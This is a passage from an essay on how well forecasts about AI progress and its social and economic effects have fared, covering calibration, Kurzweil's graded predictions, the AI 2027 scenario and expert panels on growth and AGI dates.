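The question about AI that can copy itself would bring the two sides closest together, but Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that its answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. If evaluators found such an AI, the sceptics would raise their estimate of the danger tenfold, but only to 1%. If evaluators didn't find one, the concerned group would barely lower its estimate.

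Mandatory testing divided the camps more sharply than anything else in the table, yet neither side thought it mattered for the final outcome. An outsider could use the result to see which group understands American politics better. That group could still be wrong about extinction, since skill at predicting Congress may not carry over to predicting superintelligence.

For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds before 2030. The sceptics would take notice if superforecasters became much more worried, but the median sceptic's forecast wouldn't change at all if safety researchers changed their minds. Participants probably assumed that people they trust would have good reasons. Such a change is a poor public indicator because it persuades only people who already trust the group.

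These results come from a small group chosen because its members disagreed, and some of the answers were unstable. When the concerned participants spent ten minutes on a question about escalating disasters caused by AI, their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe, if those disasters happened, was 37%. When they spent an hour on a similar question, it was 17%, lower than their estimate before considering any disasters. Some may have reasoned that early disasters would frighten governments into acting. Individual answers to the longer question included 6% and 90%, so participants had very different views of what would follow, which the median doesn't show.

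### Testing machines is not the same as testing society

The mathematics question was answered in November 2026, when the Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI. The qualifying problems included the Millennium Prize problems and those still open from David Hilbert's list, and the Riemann hypothesis is on both lists. The sceptics had thought such a result twice as likely as the concerned group had. Although the proof is an extraordinary achievement, the groups' own forecasts imply that neither should change its view of the danger by much.

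The concerned group and the sceptics largely agreed about what machines would eventually do. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI will surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But their median estimates of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future were 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. Since both groups already expect machines to become this capable, more evidence of machine ability can do little to settle their disagreement.

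Evidence about society is harder to get early. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the dispute over how fast AI will transform the economy may be hard to settle step by step, because both sides can explain what has happened so far. Fast sign-ups fit rapid change, but small effects on national productivity fit either view, as the slow start of electricity shows. These observations are about as likely under one view as the other (their likelihood ratios are close to 1), so collecting more of them won't help much.

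People can misjudge how AI affects their work. Sarma and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with the AI tools of early 2025 than without them, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Today's tools are far better, so the 19% figure is out of date, but the gap between belief and measurement is still a good reason to time people's work rather than ask them about it.

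Even a good measure can become unreliable once people have a reason to raise it. In 2020 an AI model scored about 43% on a well-known test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and by 2023 another scored 86%. Sarma and colleagues point out that some of the rise in such scores may come from test questions leaking into training data. Social indicators could become unreliable too. If investors rewarded firms for the share of staff who use AI, managers would soon find ways to raise that share, such as making everyone log in once a week.

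Useful indicators for a social forecast record what people do when something is at stake. Researchers could test whether governments are coming to need their citizens less by counting the police and military jobs they have given to machines that work without human operators. To test whether machines are becoming companions, pollsters could ask the same question about daily use in every poll, and also ask how often users cancel plans with friends. People who disagree about a forecast would still have to write down what results they expect.

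### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Forecasts about AI can affect how it develops, because investors, engineers and governments read them. Moore's Law began as Gordon Moore's observation about progress in computer chips, and the American chip industry came to use it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps. Moore himself, quoted by Sarma and colleagues, called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since every company knew that it would fall behind if its chips improved more slowly than the curve predicted.

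The steady improvement in hardware that Vinge and Kurzweil relied on therefore came partly from people trying to keep a forecast true. The improvement is still real, but this weakens the idea that it follows from a law of technology and suggests that progress could slow if the industry stopped believing in the forecast.

A forecast can also lead people to prevent what it predicts. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Their request makes sense only if AI may soon speed up its own development considerably. If governments respond and prevent that acceleration, the warning may look mistaken because what it predicted didn't happen.

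In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, six of the concerned group lowered their estimates of catastrophe during the project, and three of them cited growing attention from governments and the public. Yet the same group had often expected new policies to make little difference to their views. They also gave only a 5% chance to an enforced international pause of at least six months in AI research by 2030, and the sceptics gave it 3%. The concerned group's median estimate of catastrophe was 9% with such a pause and about 22% without one.

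Conditional forecasts deal with part of this problem. A forecaster can give one probability that AI will transform work by 2045 if governments slow AI down, and another if they don't. If governments do slow it down, nobody can mark the second forecast as wrong.

These numbers still don't measure the intervention's effect. Governments might agree to a pause because something had already gone badly wrong, so the world with a pause could be the more dangerous one even if the pause itself helped. Only one of the two worlds will exist, so one of the forecasts can never be checked. Comparing countries with different rules might give a rough idea of what would have happened, at least for effects that depend on local decisions, such as whether a hospital may let AI prescribe drugs. This would work much less well for an intelligence explosion, which would spread beyond the country where it began.

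## How accurate have such forecasts been so far?

Another way to judge a forecast for 2045 is to score earlier forecasts against what happened. One measure is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. A useful forecaster also gives higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella.

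The Brier score rewards both qualities. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Forecasters who score well on questions about next year may not do as well on questions about 2045. Small surprises add up over the decades, and long-range forecasters get very little feedback. Someone who forecasts 25 years ahead will see only one or two rounds of results in a career, while an election forecaster can learn from dozens of mistakes.

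### A test over 25 years

Very few forecasts look decades ahead and give explicit probabilities. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected some in 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored them after the 25 years had passed, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance of changes to national borders, including secessions, over the same periods. Participants spent about a minute on each country.

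| Average Brier score | Specialists | Other forecasters | Always giving the average rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | about 0.08 |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 | about 0.13 |

The last column is a demanding standard, because nobody could have known the average rate in advance. Both groups beat it, so forecasting over such periods isn't hopeless. But expertise improved only the forecasts about nuclear weapons. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of acquiring them, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists.

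The nuclear specialists were almost as accurate forecasting 25 years ahead as five. In a follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), Tetlock and colleagues measured how often forecasters would rank a country that changed above one that didn't. This figure fell from 98% to 97% for nuclear specialists, and from 86% to 75% for borders. The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested that nuclear weapons are easier to forecast because a country needs certain known things to build them, while borders change for many different local reasons. Forecasts of what AI can do may be a little like the nuclear questions, since progress depends partly on chips and money, but forecasts of how voters, courts and families will respond seem closer to the border questions.

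The study is too small to support much more than that. Only four of the forecasters in 1988 and eleven in 1997 were nuclear specialists. All the changes in nuclear status came from three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, and Pakistan tested in response to India. Tetlock and colleagues also chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance, and they describe the period as placid. Singularity forecasts concern a sudden break with the past, so skill at forecasting slow change may not help much with them.

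The same forecasters also estimated the risk of nuclear war, and their scores show how a forecasting record can mislead when the event is rare. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5%, and the others put it at 13%. None was used, so the specialists scored better. If one had been used before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse over the 10- and 25-year questions, at 0.85 against 0.73 for the others. Similarly, people who doubt that a Singularity is coming will score better every year until it comes, whether or not their doubts are reasonable.

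Many of Tetlock's forecasters also raised their probabilities too little as the period got longer. A 10% risk in each five-year period gives a 41% risk over 25 years (1 − 0.9⁵). Forecasters who gave a risk of 10% or more for the first five years mostly gave less than this formula implies for longer periods. The formula assumes the risk stays constant, which few people would assume about AI. But a forecaster whose estimates for 2030 and 2050 are nearly the same should be able to explain why.

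### Does short-range skill identify the best long-range forecasters?

A larger tournament in 2022 asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity, with some questions resolving within a few years and others in 2100. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the first 38 results. Participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with how dangerous they thought the century would be, so the tournament gives little reason to trust either the more worried or the less worried forecasters more about 2100. A correlation may still appear when more questions resolve in 2030.

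Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individuals failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". The group median was much more accurate than a typical member, though it didn't clearly beat the trend rule either. These rules do well when little happens or change is steady, but they can't predict when a trend will break.

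### Kurzweil's scores

Kurzweil has a longer public record of forecasts than most writers on the Singularity. In his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he made forecasts for 2009, 2019 and later dates. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded his 147 forecasts for 2009. He rated 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. Adding the first two groups gives his often-quoted accuracy of 86%.

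Other people gave Kurzweil much lower marks. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Stuart Armstrong (2013) split the same forecasts into 172 statements and asked volunteers to grade each one on a five-point scale from true to false. He gave each volunteer the list in a different random order. Eighteen people signed up and nine did the work, while a second group graded the statements separately. Armstrong repeated the exercise on the forecasts for 2019, with 34 volunteers and 105 statements.

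| Graders | Year forecast | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | 2%, plus 12% "partially correct" |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Second group of volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | about 24% | about 65% |

Most of the gap for 2009 comes from how generously the graders read the forecasts. Kurzweil had written that personal computers would commonly be "embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marked this as correct because people carried phones in their pockets and wore small music players as pins. He also counted a forecast as essentially correct if it was only a few years late, arguing that he had made his forecasts by decade. Armstrong observed in an earlier post, *Kurzweil's predictions*, that Kurzweil had resolved nearly every ambiguity in his own favour. Kurzweil may have done this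 deliberately, or he may have remembered his meaning differently once he knew the result.

The volunteers may also have made mistakes. Some may not have known about products that already existed, and the two groups differed by 12 percentage points on the same statements. Armstrong still considered Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster, because specific guesses about the world ten years ahead are usually wrong, but he thought Kurzweil was very bad at assessing himself. That seems fair for the 2009 predictions, but the results for 2019 are considerably worse, which should lower confidence in his predictions for 2029 and 2045.

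Kurzweil's technical forecasts had mixed results. Carbon nanotube chips haven't replaced silicon, but he was right that neural networks would be in wide use by 2019. A reader who commented on *Assessing Kurzweil* thought he tended to overestimate changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software. Several of the software forecasts, such as translation apps for conversation, came true only shortly before the deadline.

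The social forecasts varied more in accuracy. The two statements about 2019 that volunteers rated most accurate predicted that existing problems would continue: a human underclass would remain an issue, and privacy would still be a major political concern despite strong encryption. Five other statements predicted that people would routinely meet as three-dimensional images, touch one another through a fully convincing virtual environment, and often prefer this to ordinary contact, even for sex and even when the other person was nearby. Every volunteer who graded these statements rejected them. The technology they depended on didn't arrive, so we don't know whether people would have wanted it.

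Other forecasts failed for social reasons. Kurzweil expected most teaching and meetings to take place remotely by 2019. The technology was good enough by then, but people mostly preferred to meet in person until a pandemic forced many of them online in 2020. A forecaster who understood video calling well in 2015 could still have missed both the delay and its cause.

Kurzweil has also pushed back his forecast about ageing. In a 2001 essay, he expected that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. By 2024 he was giving 2029–2035 as the date for this, at least for people who look after their health. The date had moved back roughly two decades in 23 years, so the milestone was still nearly as far away as in 2001.

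### Bold forecasts and safe ones

Other well-known futurists have also had poor records. A review of people on Wikipedia's list of futurists put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku's at 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon's at 10%. The review was stricter than Armstrong's and used a different list of Kurzweil's forecasts, so his two scores aren't directly comparable. The futurists with poor records tended to apply one big idea, such as exponential growth, to every subject, and they rarely examined their past mistakes seriously. More accurate forecasters knew their subjects in depth and learned from their errors. However, the reviewer chose the accurate forecasters from memory, and forecasters are easier to remember when they have been right.

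Bryan Caplan, the economist who criticised Hanson's book, scored 100% in the same review, mainly by betting against other people's rash forecasts. His record shows good judgement about which bets to take, but it can't be compared directly with a record of bold forecasts. A list of forecasts can also mix bold statements with safe ones. Kurzweil forecast that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mostly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be conventional. Armstrong's volunteers graded these separately, so the statement about local roads could count as a correct forecast even though it was hardly a forecast.

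The early AI pioneers predicted dates that were much too soon, including Good's guess of 1978. In 1958 the economist and AI researcher Herbert Simon and his colleague Allen Newell forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the champion in a match until 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. These errors are a good reason to distrust confident dates, but they don't show that every date for AI is too early.

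Such examples can support either side. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* criticizes authors who believe in long-range forecasting for listing a few forecasts that look prescient, and skeptics for listing a few that failed badly. Grading every forecast in a book, as Armstrong did, avoids this problem within the book, but there is still a bias in which books people remember.

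### Recent progress beat most forecasts

Since 2022, most errors in forecasting AI's capabilities have been underestimates. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most. Experts had underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. What they promised in six months generally arrived in six to eighteen.

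LEAP's questions show the same pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the forecasts for a competitive programming test, and the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives those for the longest software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
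|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% chance (superforecasters); 8.6% (experts), in 2022 | Happened in July 2025 |
| Score on the programming test in 2026 | 14% (LEAP experts) | At least 33%, soon after the survey closed |
| Longest software task by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (LEAP experts, spring 2026) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
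| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026, by Todd's account |

The mathematics forecast was the furthest off. More than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences answered that survey, and their median was about 28 years too late. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He expected faster progress than most people did, but had given such a result only a 7% chance by December 2027. In July 2025, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted the advance, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit, but so many people make bold claims about AI that one of them was likely to be right.

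Todd attributes his errors to misreading the trend. Progress had sped up in 2024, and early in 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster pace continued. He also misjudged how test scores rise. They tend to follow a curve on which going from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a score that looks stuck near zero may be about to climb quickly.

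Not all forecasts have underestimated progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were nearly exact on two tests, too low on two and too high on one. On a set of very hard mathematics problems, for example, the median forecast was 40% and the best system scored 40.7%. People who expected such machines before 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later, so good forecasts of test scores don't show which group is right about the 2030s.

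The results in the table are also less independent than they look, because the same improvements in AI models raised most of them together. Suppose a forecaster gives ten events an 80% chance each, and none of them happens. If the events were independent, the chance of this would be about one in ten million, too small to attribute to bad luck. If all ten depended entirely on a single trend, the chance would be one in five. The recent record is close to a single observation, that AI improved faster than most people expected over a few years. Although this is good evidence that those people misjudged this trend, it is a weaker basis for expecting them to misjudge the next one.

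### Grading *AI 2027*

The best-known recent scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is detailed enough to check claim by claim. In it, AI takes over programming and then advances to superintelligence, all during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were somewhat later. This is possible because a year can be likelier than any other even if most of the probability lies after it.

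In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, progress that takes about eight months in the scenario takes a year in reality. In July 2026, with more data, they revised the figure to about 75%.

| Measure | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a test of software repairs, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
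| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

A scenario that many people thought absurdly fast turned out to be only somewhat too fast. Actual revenue, however, later far exceeded its forecast. Todd notes that the scenario's largest AI company has annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's actual figure was around $65 billion.

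Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own forecasts, as Kurzweil had. They made the grading easier to check by publishing a spreadsheet of every numerical forecast, and they admitted that one of their original graphs contained an error. The overall result still depended on how they combined the forecasts. Averaging over categories gave between 58% and 66%, averaging over individual forecasts gave 75%, and the median was 84%. They relied on their own judgement to mark most of the verbal forecasts as on pace. One of these was that coding agents would take instructions through office chat programs. They saw little sign that this was common but thought the spirit of the forecast was right, a verdict a little like Kurzweil's "essentially correct".

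The forecasters have revised their dates in the meantime. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of programming from late 2029 to mid-2028, because coding agents had improved faster than expected. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, which, if right, puts the speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. The forecasters now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow things down. It is sensible to change a forecast in response to evidence, but a grader must then score each dated version so that the forecasters can't take credit for whichever one came closest.

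*AI 2027* has so far been graded mostly on its forecasts about machines and the companies that build them. Its larger claims, about superintelligence and how people would respond to it, concern events that haven't happened yet.

### Forecasts about the economy

Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or total employment by now. According to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, forecasters in an earlier tournament also did better on the economy than on AI. They underestimated progress on tests of AI but overestimated economic indicators only slightly, by an amount small enough to be chance. The 421 people in Epoch AI's survey more clearly overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did.

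Recent forecasts of AI capabilities have therefore mostly been too slow, while forecasts that the wider economy would hardly change have been accurate. Forecasters also underestimated how much people would pay for AI and use it. The same 421 people forecast that three AI companies would have a combined yearly revenue rate of $16 billion at the end of 2025, and the true figure was $30.4 billion. Todd adds that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by then, but the actual share was 5.7%. The higher spending and use had no visible effect on national totals.

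These results are compatible because GDP and total employment are so large. Even $100 billion a year in revenue is about a third of one percent of US GDP, and some of that money comes from abroad. Forecasters could be wrong about revenue by a factor of two and still be right about GDP. Similarly, total employment can hold steady while firms hire fewer young people for the most exposed jobs.

Predicting little change over a year or two is also the safest kind of forecast, as the "nothing will change" rule showed in the 2022 tournament. Little economic change by 2026 is consistent with even Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, so it is strong evidence only against forecasts of an upheaval by now.

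Some people who forecast little economic change were also right for the wrong reason. Someone who thought in 2024 that AI would stay too weak to matter was right about the employment figures but underestimated how much AI would improve. The evidence better supports Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow effects, because they said in advance that it would hold even if capabilities advanced quickly.

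The faster progress should change some forecasts about society more than others, depending on what sets their dates. Suppose someone expected machines to be able to do most office work by 2040 and large job losses to follow by 2055. If the machines arrive in 2030 and firms still need fifteen years to reorganise, the losses should come by 2045. If the timing depends mainly on laws, or on a generation of managers retiring, 2055 may still be the better guess.

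## What do expert panels expect, and can agreement stand in for accuracy?

Nobody can score a forecast about 2050 yet, but researchers can ask many informed people for one and see how much they agree. The Forecasting Research Institute does this every month through LEAP, the panel that made the companionship forecasts. It has more than 300 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and staff of AI companies. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the US public also answer, and panelists explain their reasoning in writing.

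For many questions, panelists give separate forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. A panelist who thinks rapid progress is unlikely can still forecast its effects on hospitals or elections. But the scenarios stop at 2030, so even the slow one does not specify what machines will be able to do by 2050 or 2100.

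### Longer and richer lives, but hardly happier ones

Two rounds of the survey from mid-2026 cover the largest social forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the hopeful ones in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* and the dangers in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

| Median expert's forecast | Recent figure | If AI progress is slow | If it is rapid |
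|---|---|---|---|
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 2.5 million (2023) | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $21 billion (2025) | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Chance that an AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | – | 2% | 10% |

The forecast of 95 years by 2100 implies only somewhat faster gains than in the past. US life expectancy rose by about 13 years in the 77 years from 1946 to 2023. A rise from 79 to 95 would add 16 years in the next 77, or about two and a half months per year. Kurzweil expects much faster gains, a full year per year, for health-conscious people by the mid-2030s.

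Many panelists applied the diffusion argument to medicine. They doubted that new treatments would do much about tuberculosis or malaria in the near term, because people die of these diseases largely for lack of money and working health systems.

If progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. At 5% an economy doubles in about 14 years rather than 35, still far longer than the few weeks Hanson expects for an economy of ems. The median expert gives a one-in-ten chance that growth will be at least 10%. Developing economies gain much less in these forecasts, growing at close to 6% even with rapid progress, compared with 4.4% in 2025. Some panelists thought robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and prevent poorer ones from developing through it, as they have in the past.

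Panelists nevertheless expect people to be about as satisfied with their lives in 2040 as they are now. The polling company Gallup asks people around the world to place their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10. The average was 5.44 in 2025 and had barely moved in over a decade, despite a pandemic. Most groups' median forecasts put it at only about 5.5 or 5.6 in 2040, however fast AI advances. Some panelists expect few people to share in the new wealth, and some fear a "crisis in human purpose", similar to the struggle for meaning that Kurzweil predicts.

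AI could improve people's lives without raising their ladder scores, because the top of the ladder stands for the best life a person can imagine, and people may imagine better lives as their own improve. Panelists also expect users to value AI highly. They think the average US chatbot user would want about $450 to give up AI for a month in 2026, and $1,500 in 2030 if progress is rapid, although a minority of heavy users raise the average.

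The Forecasting Research Institute reported that in an earlier round, 68% of experts and 67% of the public expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years, compared with 51% of superforecasters. Even so, most experts expected AI's overall effect on the United States to be positive.

### Will more large countries become authoritarian?

The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040. The Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index classes two of them, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The median expert expects about the same number in 2040, but gives a roughly 25% chance that two of the other eight will also be authoritarian by then if AI progress is rapid. Those eight include the United States, India and Germany. Panelists who gave higher figures argued that AI would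 strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression.

This question lets people test part of the fear that citizens will lose leverage. However, the index might miss the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because elections could remain free even if it happened.

In the same round, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This didn't count as restricting an initial release, because Anthropic had already released both models. Resolving the question as "yes" because a government had intervened would repeat Kurzweil's practice of calling near misses "essentially correct".

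### The panel's dates for AGI

Under LEAP's strict definition of AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as a person. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date is 2047.

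An expert who held all these median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and would reach even odds only some time between 2050 and 2065. The summary "experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out the factor of 0.8. The question is also about when panelists will *agree* that AGI has arrived, so someone who expects them to be slow to agree should give a later date than the one on which they expect AGI itself.

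Panelists surveyed in April and May 2026 expected more from AI than they had in mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them to place AI's impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. The average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Experts gave an 11% chance to level 10, the level closest to a Singularity.

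### What economists expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, put similar questions to 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They described three scenarios for 2030, which are more concrete than most. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it can do better work than any freelance programmer, paralegal or customer service agent. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate scenario 47% and the rapid scenario 14%.

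| Median forecast of yearly US GDP growth | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, if rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Even with rapid progress, the economists expect growth far below the 15.4% in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. In the rapid scenario, they expect the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one to fall from about 62% today to 55% by 2050. Experts attribute roughly half of that fall, or about 10 million lost jobs, to AI. The richest tenth of households would own 80% of all wealth. Each of these figures has a precedent in American history, and 55% is about the level before women entered paid work in large numbers.

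If the economists are right, more than half of adults will still be in the labour force decades after machines have overtaken people at most tasks, and Vinge's small working elite will not have appeared by 2050. Their explanations rely heavily on historical growth rates and the slow adoption of earlier technologies. That is sensible if AI resembles those technologies, which is the point in dispute.

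The sample is also small. The researchers invited 4,866 experts, and 147 of them, about 3%, completed a survey that took eight hours on average. Only two of the 69 economists came from the list of famous names, which included Nobel laureates. The researchers adjusted the economists' results for experience and continent, but they couldn't adjust for any difference in outlook between experts who completed the survey and those who didn't.

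### Do people disagree about the machines or about their effects?

Suppose two economists agree that growth will be 8% if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it isn't. One gives rapid progress a 40% chance and the other 10%, so they expect growth of 4.4% and 2.6%. Their forecasts differ only because they disagree about how likely rapid progress is. Two others might both give rapid progress a 10% chance but disagree widely about how much growth would follow.

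Karger and colleagues found that experts' forecasts of growth around 2050 differed mostly because experts disagreed about growth within a given scenario, not about the chance of rapid progress. Each expert's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario made up about 69% of the total variation in the forecasts, and disagreement between experts about that growth made up 26%. The remaining 5% came from the difference between the rapid scenario and the other two, including less than one percentage point from experts giving rapid progress different chances.

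This calculation probably understates how much views about AI progress matter. The scenarios describe AI in 2030, while the growth forecasts run to 2050. An expert who expects slow progress until 2030 and superintelligence in 2040 would forecast very high growth for 2050 even in the slow scenario. The calculation would count this as a view about economics. It would also count views about how quickly firms adopt AI as views about AI's effects.

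*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,980 US adults with 1,334 staff of Anthropic, the company that published the study, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. These sample sizes, and the averages and growth rates below, come from a Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026).

| August 2026 | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
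| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Say AI cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less | 26% (of those who use it at work) | 59% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by 2030 | 5% (of workers) | Over half |
| Average share of own work that AI could do by 2030 | 28% (of workers) | 75% |
| US growth in 2030 when Anthropic's economic model uses the median answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

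In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The two groups seem to roughly agree on how the labour market works but disagree about what AI can do. Differing beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to the gap between their growth forecasts.

The two studies are compatible. The economists gave fairly similar, low odds of rapid progress, so differences in those odds couldn't explain much of their disagreement. Anthropic's staff, however, differ sharply from the public on what machines will be able to do. Some of the gap in the table isn't disagreement, since a programmer who says 75% and a nurse who says 28% could both be right about their own jobs.

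Anthropic's staff may know more than the public, because they use new models early and all day. But they also read the same internal results, talk to one another and chose to work for a company that expects powerful AI soon. When 91% of such a group agree, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it would be if they had formed their views independently.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

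Organisers of short-range tournaments can reward accuracy once outcomes are known. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) explains why this fails for some of the most important questions. Forecasters may not live to see the outcome, and nobody can collect a prize after a global catastrophe. Someone who is paid only if a firm survives also has an incentive to report that it won't go bankrupt.

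Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed rewarding forecasters for agreement as a substitute for accuracy. Organisers randomly split forecasters into two groups, ask both the same question and reward each group for how close its median answer is to the other's. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, the idea is that if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

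In the main experiment, 1,284 people recruited online made forecasts on ten tasks. Some earned rewards for accuracy, some earned them for predicting the answers of a team of superforecasters, and a control group had neither incentive. Those rewarded for predicting the superforecasters' answers were as accurate as those rewarded for accuracy, and both groups were more accurate than the control group.

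Lehmann points out that this experiment differed slightly from the proposed method, because the superforecasters were a separate team whose rewards depended on what actually happened. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary people forecast better when they try to match skilled forecasters who are trying to be right, but not what happens when two groups predict only each other and there is never a result to check against. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding answers that nobody can check, and found the evidence too sparse and weak to recommend using them yet.

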